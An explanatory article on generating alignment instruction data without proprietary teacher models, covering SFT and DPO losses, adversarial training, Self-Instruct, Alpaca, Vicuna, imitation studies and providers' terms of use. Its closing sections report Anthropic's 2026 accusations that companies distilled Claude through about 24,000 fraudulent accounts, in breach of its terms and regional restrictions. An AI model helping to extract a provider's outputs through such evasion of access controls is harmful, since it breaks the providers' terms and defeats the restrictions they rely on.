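# Generating Alignment Instruction Data for Language Models Without Proprietary Teacher Models

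## What instruction data is and where a teacher can enter

Instruction data is a collection of example requests and answers from which a language model learns to behave as an assistant. A language model is a program that estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after any stretch of text. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, then on instruction data. People once wrote nearly all of that data. Since 2023, other language models have written much of it, and many of those models belong to companies that keep the parameters private and sell access. How much a developer needs such models depends on what instruction data does in training and how many steps of the process involve a second model.

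The basic unit is the instruction-response pair, one request with one answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn language models into assistants, gives a playful one: the request is "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" and the answer is "Oh just 6." Software joins the two into a single sequence, with special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model so that the response becomes more probable, token by token. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

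$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1,\dots,I_m,\,C_1,\dots,C_{j-1})$$

where the $I$ are the tokens of the instruction and the $C$ those of the response. Suppose that "Oh just 6." splits into three tokens and that the model at first gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Their contributions (in natural logarithms) are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is about 4.61. If training lifts the probabilities to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the loss falls to 2.12. The tokens of the request serve as context for every prediction but add nothing to the sum. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) makes this explicit with a factor of 1 for each response token and 0 for each input token.

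Engineers call this prompt masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that training on prompts wastes effort and can lead the model to memorise them. The evidence is mixed. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the instruction tokens as well as the answers. With one set of 13,533 examples that had long instructions and short answers, this raised the model's score on a test of open-ended answers from 4.42 to 9.78 per cent. With a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the score stayed at about 33 per cent. They attribute the gains to less overfitting and do not propose their method as a replacement for prompt masking.

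Under masking, then, the student learns to imitate whoever wrote the responses. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so SFT makes the answer "six helicopters" more probable just as it would a correct answer. The quality of what the student learns therefore depends on where the responses come from.

### Base models, tuned models and teachers

A base model has learned only to continue text. Lambert gave two 405-billion-parameter models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of years in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

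Knowledge accounts for only part of the gap. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the base model LLaMA-13B was competitive on conventional tests, but when asked for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, it gave three about increasing the money supply. Fairly little data can change such behaviour. In one of Lambert's exercises, a base model with about a billion parameters is trained on No Robots, a human-written dataset. At first it rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers that end where they should.

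When the responses come from a model, that model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. A teacher can be open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it, or proprietary, meaning its weights are closed and users can reach it only through its owner's service. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

In the original form of distillation, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025), a student imitates the teacher's whole output distribution, known as soft labels. If a teacher gives "Paris" 0.7, "Lyon" 0.2 and other tokens the rest, the student learns all of those numbers. That requires access to the teacher's probabilities and often, as Lambert notes, a shared vocabulary of tokens. A student trained on text sees only the token the teacher produced. Lambert traces distillation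 on text to Kim and Rush (2016), who replaced the teacher's distribution over all possible sentences with one highly probable sentence. The resulting loss is the SFT formula above with the teacher's words as $C$. Distillation on text is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the finished dataset may not show that a model wrote it.

Developers have strong reasons to use teacher models. Lambert judges that model-written text has largely replaced human-written text in SFT data, because stronger models now write better answers at scale than most people do, except on some of the hardest problems. The datasets have also grown too large to write by hand. Stanford's Alpaca, released in 2023, had 52,000 examples, and Tülu 3 has about a million.

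### Preference pairs and model judges

SFT shows a model what to write and never what to avoid. A preference pair supplies both: two responses to one instruction, one marked as better. To learn from such pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score $r$ and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

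Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the first response is preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. A reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces this score. It is trained to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over many pairs. In the classic recipe, developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

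Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution of that penalised problem, which expresses the best model in terms of the reward, and turned it round to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(y) = \beta\, s(y) + c, \qquad s(y) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

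Here $y$ is a response to a given instruction, $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ its probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ its probability under a frozen reference copy (usually the model after SFT) and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The term $c$ depends only on the instruction. It is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the pairs and the two models:

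$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_c) - \beta\, s(y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket becomes 0.14 and the loss 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. Because the loss depends only on the gap, DPO can also lower the probability of both responses, so long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert calls this preference displacement and adds that its practical effect is not well understood.

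A person or a model has to mark the better response. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a preference label costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a strong model. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Zheng and colleagues distinguish pairwise comparison, where the judge sees two answers and picks one or declares a tie, from scoring a single answer. Either method can also include a reference solution. In 2023 they found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another, though model judges have biases, including one toward longer answers.

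Judges also produce the most common measure of success in this field, the win rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the probability that a model's response is preferred over its opponent's, and shows that raw verdicts from a model judge can rank models differently from human votes. A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent and the judge. AlpacaEval 1.0, the test behind Shi and colleagues' scores above, compares a model with OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 and uses GPT-4 as judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 as the opponent and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In Shi and colleagues' results, the tuned Llama 2 7B has a win rate of 79 per cent on AlpacaEval 1.0 and 6.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0.

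### The generative adversarial game

Several ways of training without a teacher's ratings put a second, learning component in the judge's place. The idea comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who worked with images. A generator $G$ produces samples. A discriminator $D$ receives a sample and estimates the probability that it is real, meaning that it came from the training data and not from the generator. The two train against each other on one objective:

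$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity by pushing $D$ towards 1 on real samples and 0 on generated ones, and the generator's updates lower it. In practice the two alternate, with one or more discriminator steps followed by one generator step.

For a fixed generator the best discriminator has a simple form. A sample $x$ contributes $p_{\text{real}} \log D + p_{\text{generated}} \log(1-D)$ to the objective, where the two weights are its probabilities under the two sources. Setting the derivative to zero gives

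$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{generated}}(x)}$$

Suppose an instruction has only two possible responses. The real source gives the first one 80 per cent of the time, and the generator gives it 50 per cent of the time. The best discriminator scores the first response 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, and the second 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. Training therefore pushes the generator to produce the first response more often, until it also reaches 80 per cent. Both scores are then 0.5, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the best discriminator as a density ratio, since the score depends only on how much likelier a response is under one source than under the other. The score measures how closely responses resemble the reference responses, not how good those references are. If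 a proprietary model wrote the references, a perfect generator copies that model.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game's only optimum is a generator that matches the real data exactly. The proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is optimal at every step, and no real network meets these assumptions. They also warned that a generator can collapse onto a few outputs if it trains too long against an outdated discriminator. In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) use similar assumptions to extend two results to language models: the formula for the optimal discriminator and the proof that the optimal generator matches the real data.

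A discriminator's gradient cannot flow back into a text generator as it does into an image generator. An image generator outputs continuous values, so the gradient can indicate that a pixel should be slightly darker, and that correction reaches the generator's parameters. A language model computes probabilities and then draws one token from a fixed vocabulary, and the gradient cannot pass through that draw. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN* that slightly changing a token makes little sense, because the vocabulary probably has no token that matches the change.

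Yu and colleagues addressed this problem with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a complete response, the discriminator scores it, and the score serves as a reward. The update raises the log-probability of the response's tokens in proportion to the reward, so in the example above it weights the first response by 0.62 each time the generator produces it, and the second by 0.29. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the first response gains probability at the second's expense. To assign credit within a response, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each partial response several times and averaged the scores. The update resembles SFT, except that the student itself wrote the text, which makes this on-policy training, and the discriminator determines the weight on each token. Training against a reward model requires reinforcement learning because of the same problem.

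### Where an outside model can enter

According to Lambert, developers now use language models to produce training data by writing and rewriting prompts, answering them, choosing between answers and filtering the results. An outside model can enter at five places, counting the model that a developer starts from and the tests at the end.

1. **The starting model.** A developer who begins with a tuned model takes over whatever its makers trained it on. Lambert describes distilling data from closed commercial models into smaller open-weight ones as common practice. A downloadable tuned model may thus already have learned from a proprietary teacher that the developer never contacts.

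2. **The instructions.** A model can write new requests from a small human-written seed set. Under masking the student does not learn to produce this text, but it does determine which tasks the student practises.

3. **The responses.** This is the most direct entry, since every token the teacher writes becomes a target. It includes both halves of a preference pair and the reference responses of an adversarial game. The teacher here need not be proprietary: the makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, both of them open-weight.

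4. **The selection of examples.** A model judge or reward model decides which responses stay, or which of two counts as better. None of its own words need reach the student, but its tastes do. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while model-made preference data has little noise and a strong bias, which then runs through the whole set.

5. **The evaluation.** AlpacaEval uses proprietary models as both opponent and judge. This does not train the student, unless developers use the scores to choose between versions of it, and then the judge's preferences help to shape the final model after all.

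Claims of independence usually cover only some of these five points. Wu and colleagues compare seven methods by the rewards they depend on, the text they generate and how they filter or supervise it. They list the reward dependency of two, Self-Instruct and their own method, as "None". The comparison has no column for the starting model's history or the final judge. "Without a proprietary teacher" can mean without one at a single point, at several, or at all five. A method that writes all its own responses may still depend on a closed model for its starting model or its choice of examples.

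## How Self-Instruct has a model write its own examples

In Self-Instruct, a base model writes both the requests and the answers for its own supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, tried it on GPT-3, a closed base model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI sold access to. The method relies on a base model's ability to continue text. A ninth task is a likely continuation of a numbered list of eight, and an answer is a likely continuation of a new task that follows several tasks with worked answers.

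### From 175 tasks to 52,445

Wang and colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks by hand with their labmates. Each task has an instruction, such as "Sort the given list ascendingly", and an output. Some tasks also need an input, which in this example is a list of numbers. The instruction and any input form the request in an instruction-response pair, and the output is the response. An input and its output together are called an instance, and one instruction can have several instances.

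To get new instructions, a program draws eight from the pool, six written by humans and two that the model wrote earlier. It puts them in a prompt that begins "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends with "Task 9:". The model continues the list, up to Task 15 at most. The two model-written instructions add variety, and the six human-written ones presumably keep the list from drifting.

Next, the program prompts the model to label whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt includes 12 examples of classification instructions and 19 of other instructions. The label determines whether the model writes the task's input or its output first. For non-classification tasks, which are the majority, it writes the input first.

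Writing the input before the label produced lopsided data for classification tasks. When GPT-3 wrote examples for detecting grammatical errors, its sentences were usually correct, so most examples would have had the same label. A student model can fit such data by always giving that label. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model name the possible labels first and then write an input for each. One example in their prompt gives the label "mixed", then a sentence that praises a restaurant's flavour and complains about its slow service.

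A filter then removes near-copies. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, for texts of $m$ and $n$ words,

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{m+n}$$

"Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" each have seven words and share six in order, so they score 12/14, or 0.86, and the filter drops the second. "Compose a few verses about the ocean" asks for much the same thing as the first, but it shares only "a", "about" and "the" with it, so it scores 6/14, or 0.43, and passes. The filter can also drop an instruction that asks for something different. Swapping the two scales in "Convert the temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit"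 changes the task, but the two versions share five of their seven words in order and score 0.71.

Simpler rules drop instructions that mention images, pictures or graphs, instructions that are too long or too short, outputs that only repeat the input, and instances that pair the same input with different outputs. The selection uses no model judge or reward model. The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances and cost about $600 in fees to OpenAI. The outputs are short, averaging 19 words.

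### Why faulty examples still help

One member of the team checked 200 of the instructions, with one instance each. Of these, 92 per cent described a valid task, 79 per cent had a suitable input and 58 per cent had an acceptable output. Only 54 per cent were valid in every field. For the instruction "What is your salary?", GPT-3 wrote Python code that returns a stored salary. For "The house on fire! go!", it wrote instructions to fill a pan at the kitchen tap.

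Wang and colleagues argue that such data can still guide training, because most of the faulty examples have the right format or are partly correct. Before tuning, GPT-3 had a more basic problem, which was that it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should. The advice about the fire is poor, but it answers the request with a list of steps and then ends. Supervised fine-tuning makes both that behaviour and the bad advice more likely. The bad advice probably does limited damage, since GPT-3 wrote it and was likely to give similar answers anyway.

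### Results with GPT-3

The team trained GPT-3 on the whole set through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for another $338. They tested it on 119 tasks, with 100 examples each, from SuperNI (Super-NaturalInstructions), a collection of language-processing tasks, giving it only a definition of each task. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale up to 100.

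| Model | Instruction data | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | Training data of T0, an earlier tuned model | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001, OpenAI's own tuned GPT-3 | Private user data and human annotations | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | SuperNI's training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct and SuperNI's training tasks | 51.6 |

Much of the 33-point rise probably comes from GPT-3 learning to stop once it has answered. If a model gives a correct one-word answer and then adds 49 stray words, its ROUGE-L score is about 4 out of 100. T5-LM, a base model with a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 25.7 without instruction tuning, so GPT-3's 6.8 is very unlikely to reflect how much it knew. The gains on SuperNI also levelled off after only a few hundred instructions. This could be because the model was mainly learning the form of an answer, though Wang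 and colleagues suggest it was because the generated tasks differ from typical SuperNI tasks.

Because SuperNI leans towards classification, the team also wrote 252 tasks closer to what users ask for, such as drafting emails and writing code. Two team members rated the answers from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid) without knowing which model had produced them. Counting A and B as success, the self-trained GPT-3 came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT-001 and clearly beat versions of GPT-3 tuned on the T0 or SuperNI data. One weakness is that the raters had helped write both the tasks and the paper. They agreed well on which answers were acceptable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Adding data improved results up to about 16,000 instructions but helped little after that.

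Self-Instruct also tested how much the faulty outputs hurt performance. It kept GPT-3's instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model then available, write new outputs for all of them. GPT-3 trained on this version did 10 per cent better in the human evaluation, so its instructions were good enough to build on, but its outputs had held it back. The improved version is distillation, because a stronger, tuned model wrote the outputs. Alpaca soon used the same model to write its whole dataset.

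The original version of Self-Instruct had no separate teacher. GPT-3 was proprietary, but it both generated the examples and was trained on them. As a base model, it had no instruction tuning to pass on. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Unnatural Instructions, a parallel project that generated its data with InstructGPT-002, which was already tuned. The method does not require a closed model, but it may require a capable one, since Wang and colleagues suspected it would work best with large models.

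### Small open models

The evidence from small models supports that suspicion. *REFINE-AF* (Roy, Ray and colleagues, 2025) repeated the recipe with three open-weight base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, using the same 175 seeds and the same 0.7 limit. Generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days. After training on their own data, the three models scored between 6.0 and 6.4 on SuperNI, close to GPT-3's score before tuning. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but these results show nothing like GPT-3's large gain. *REFINE-AF* then added reinforcement learning, with rewards from small models that rated qualities such as naturalness and coherence. This improved scores on about two thirds of the tasks but raised the averages by less than 0.2 points.

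Other teams have divided the work between a base model and a tuned one. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) found that base models write more varied examples and tuned models write better ones. In 500 generated newsgroup posts, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B covered 19 of 20 topics, while the tuned version covered 14. They had the base model write drafts and a tuned model correct them. They then trained a tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 generated maths problems and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy was 17.8 per cent with problems from the tuned 70B model alone, 22.4 per cent with the base model's drafts, and 29.8 per cent with drafts that the tuned model had corrected. It reached 35.8 per cent with the proprietary GPT-4o as corrector, so the open corrector achieved more than half of the gain over the raw drafts that GPT-4o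 did.

A model can also plan before it writes. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-4B two human-made seed problems and had it reason step by step towards a new problem and its answer. Qwen3-4B then solved each new problem several times, and they kept the problem only if the most common answer matched the one originally written with it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these problems by reinforcement learning on the final answers. The percentages below are averages over four tests of mathematics and science.

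| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1 |
| Self-Instruct problems, answers without reasoning | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct problems, answers with reasoning | 49.5 |
| Planned problems, answers with reasoning | 53.0 |
| The same after filtering | 57.2 |

Planning the problems accounts for 3.5 points of this, and better answers account for more. Qwen3-4B is also a tuned model, so the student learned from a tuned teacher of its own size. In the variant closest to the original Self-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote both the problems and the answers and reached 42.1 per cent. When the tuned model planned the problems and the base model answered them, the best result was 44.6 per cent. A small base model can learn something from its own examples, but most of the larger gains depended on a tuned model's answers, as they had with InstructGPT-003.

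For open-ended requests, Yu and colleagues trained the tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on preference pairs selected by an open reward model. With proprietary GPT-4 models as judges, planned instructions gave an average win rate of 53.9 per cent, against 47.4 for Self-Instruct and 46.8 for instructions people typed into a chatbot. A shorter reasoning prompt gave 46.6 per cent, so the benefit depended on a detailed plan.

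*Evolution without Large Models* (2025) keeps a proprietary teacher but gives it a much smaller role. The teacher, gpt-3.5-turbo, reads ten batches of ten examples and writes general principles for good data, such as keeping the output logically organised. A small open-weight model, Zephyr-7B, then writes 20,000 examples with these principles in its prompt. The proprietary model handled 18,264 tokens, and Zephyr-7B handled 3.9 million. Gemma-2B, a student with two billion parameters, averaged 37.0 per cent on six tests after training on data Zephyr-7B wrote without the principles, 38.9 per cent with the principles, and 39.1 per cent with data from GPT-4.

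The principles raised the score of a second student, Qwen-1.8B, from 38.6 to 40.1 per cent, but it had scored 40.2 per cent before any tuning. When Gemma-2B wrote the data, the principles made no difference, perhaps because the model was too small to follow them. The generator Zephyr may also have been trained on a closed model's output, since the paper that introduced it is titled *Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment*.

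### Generation without seed examples

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classifies Self-Instruct as "seed expansion" and distinguishes it from direct prompting, in which a model works only from a description of the topic and format. *DS²-INSTRUCT* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) uses such a description to produce data for specialist fields such as finance and medicine. The model lists 50 keywords for the field, then repeatedly adds more basic and more advanced concepts, along with terms from retrieved human-written documents. It writes questions for these keywords at different levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. The model then answers each question several times. The program keeps the most common answer, or drops the question if too few answers agree.

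One of the three researchers checked 500 pairs and judged 91 per cent of the responses valid in school mathematics and 95 per cent in medicine, far above the 58 per cent in the original Self-Instruct audit. The generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was also far stronger than GPT-3. It is a tuned open-weight model about ten times the size of the student models, so the method removes the human-written seeds but adds a teacher model.

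Xu and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using the same generator for a version of Self-Instruct with human-written seeds from each field. They trained each student on 6,000 examples per field and averaged its scores over seven tests.

| Student | Untrained | Self-Instruct | DS²-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 51.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.7 | 20.3 | 37.8 |

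The two models that started weakest gained the most. As with GPT-3 on SuperNI, part of their improvement may come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary text instead of seed examples or a teacher model. A program labels any paragraph with a question mark as a question and every other paragraph as an answer, and a model tidies the wording. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Base then train each other. The first answers the questions, and the second learns to recover each question from its answer. The second then writes questions for the answer paragraphs, and the first learns to recover the paragraphs from those questions. During training, each copy learns to produce text that comes from the corpus, in response to prompts written by the other copy. The final dataset combines both sets of pairs, so it also contains answers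 that the first copy wrote.

On text from the how-to site WikiHow, training on the filtered version of this data gave an average of 51.1 per cent on four tests, compared with 47.1 for the untrained model and 51.0 for training on pairs that GPT-4o mini had completed. On Dolly, a dataset with more varied tasks, the filtered data gave 51.0 per cent, while the original pairs gave 53.5. Shen and colleagues also report 54.2 per cent on Alpaca-GPT4, close to the 55.0 per cent from the complete pairs. But the text treated as raw there came from a dataset built with GPT-4, so the two copies were still learning from a proprietary model's writing.

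## Alpaca and the distillation of proprietary assistants

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) kept the Self-Instruct procedure but used a stronger model to generate the data. The Stanford team used the same 175 human-written seeds to prompt text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues had called InstructGPT-003. The model generated 52,000 instructions and an answer to each, and the team then trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on these pairs.

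Using a different model to write the training data turned the method into distillation. OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-003 to behave as an assistant, and LLaMA could learn this behaviour from that model's answers without OpenAI's private training data.

The data cost less than $500, compared with about $600 for Self-Instruct's data, partly because Taori and colleagues simplified the procedure. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Five student members of the team then compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on Self-Instruct's user-oriented tasks, without knowing which model had produced which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

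Taori and colleagues were surprised by this result and warned that their test was small. They also found that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city has not been since 1974. Its answers were short, like those of text-davinci-003. The team later closed the public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

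### Vicuna and the 90 per cent claim

The Vicuna Team (2023) used requests written by members of the public. It collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and trained LLaMA 13B on ChatGPT's replies. The training cost about $300. Many of the conversations had several turns, so the training data also included answers to follow-up questions.

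A proprietary model had written every response Vicuna was trained on, and another, GPT-4, ran the evaluation. GPT-4 generated test questions, the team chose 80 of them, and GPT-4 then compared the models' answers in pairs, scoring each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total to ChatGPT's 693, or 92 per cent. The team announced that Vicuna had more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

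The scores warrant caution. GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers 638 points when comparing them with ChatGPT's and 704 when comparing them with Alpaca's, so the scores depended on the competing answer. Reporting a model's total as a percentage of another's also makes weak models look strong. LLaMA 13B, which had no instruction tuning, got 74 per cent of Vicuna's total when the two were compared.

### What the imitators had learned

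Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such student models matched ChatGPT's abilities or only its style. They built two training sets. The broad one consisted of ChatGPT output that people had already published: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 examples from chat servers. The narrow one had 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT generated these from ten seed examples, with five included in the prompt at a time.

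Gudibande and colleagues trained the 1.5B-parameter GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of the broad data. On 255 new prompts, 71 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, though they favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

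However, the broad data did not raise accuracy on tests with known answers (exam questions, programming problems and Natural Questions), and in some cases accuracy fell. The narrow data did help on the task it imitated.

| Model | Training data | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 |
| LLaMA 7B | Narrow | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 |
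| LLaMA 13B | Narrow | 27 |
| ChatGPT | Not applicable | 31 |

With the narrow data, LLaMA 13B closed 7 of the 11 points between itself and ChatGPT. Some of these changes probably reflect the form of the answers. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so "The song was performed by Frank Sinatra" can be marked wrong when the expected answer is "Frank Sinatra". Conversational training encourages the longer answer, while the narrow set contained answers of a few words. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that the declines came from a conflict between chat-style data and the tests, but this explains the lack of progress in programming less easily.

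The raters had seen real changes, but mostly in style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used a list 13 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the most heavily trained imitator and 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57 per cent of the untuned model's answers and 98 per cent of the imitator's. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker without technical training could easily miss that. The team had left programming prompts out of the human evaluation because crowd workers could not review them reliably.

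As the amount of imitation data grew, the raters' scores levelled off early and accuracy stayed flat or fell, while a larger base model improved both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to draw on them. Their imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining text, too little to supply what LLaMA had never learned.

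They also object to using a stronger teacher at all. If the teacher can name a song's singer and the student can't, supervised fine-tuning still rewards the student for producing the name, which may teach it the more general habit of naming somebody whenever it is asked. A student trained on its own answers faces less of this pressure, because those answers draw on what it has already learned. The study did not test this explanation directly.

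Imitation did teach the student models some safety behavior from ChatGPT. They produced less toxic text than their base models and declined some requests as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues thought imitation was a highly effective way for developers who already have a strong base model to avoid paying for human-written examples.

### Reasoning traces and stronger students

The 2023 experiments used small base models, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ChatGPT's finished answers. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that reinforcement learning or more selective data collection might do better, and adversarial methods such as Lion and GAD were later designed to get more from a proprietary teacher. Many teacher models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which includes intermediate steps that a finished answer leaves out.

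Anthropic measured how much those steps help a student. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 per cent. The article does not give the student's score before training, so the total gain from imitation is unknown. The 8.6-point gap still shows that the content of the teacher's text can affect accuracy on difficult tasks.

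OpenAI ran a similar comparison with two copies of one base model. One copy learned from exact reasoning traces, and the other from the summaries and final answers that users see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Both companies want to keep their models' reasoning private, which gives them an interest in showing its value, but their results fit the Qwen3-4B experiments described above, in which the student learned more from answers with reasoning than from answers without it.

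The claim that imitation transfers only style is therefore too strong for later models. The newer evidence better fits a narrower version of the 2023 result, in which students improve mainly on the kinds of task their training data covers. The SWE-bench student was trained on reasoning and tested on reasoning about code, much as LLaMA improved on Natural Questions after training on thousands of similar questions. Neither company's comparison shows that a student acquires a teacher's broad factual knowledge or that a capable base model is unnecessary.

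### What the terms of use forbid

Alpaca's makers limited it to academic research, partly because Meta's licence for LLaMA ruled out commercial use and OpenAI's terms prohibited developing models that compete with its own. The Vicuna Team released its model's weights but did not plan to release the conversations used to train it. The team made its demo subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for generated data and ShareGPT's privacy practices.

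Such restrictions became standard among the large providers. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's terms for its Gemini developer service also barred customers from using the services to build competing models. These clauses cover how customers use the outputs, so they can apply even to customers who pay full price for every answer. They do not treat distillation as wrong in itself. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls it a legitimate and widely used method and says AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

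It is less clear how such terms apply to outputs that somebody else has published. A contract ordinarily binds the people who agree to it, but datasets can be shared repeatedly, and a developer who uses one may never have accepted the original provider's terms. Gudibande and colleagues assembled their broad dataset without using OpenAI's service, and they left open the legal and ethical questions this raised.

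### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of breaking its terms through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also accused them of violating its regional restrictions, because it did not sell access to Claude in China.

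According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic also describes two uses that don't require the student model to copy Claude's answers. DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against written criteria, which would make Claude a reward model for another system's training, and some distillers generate tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning.

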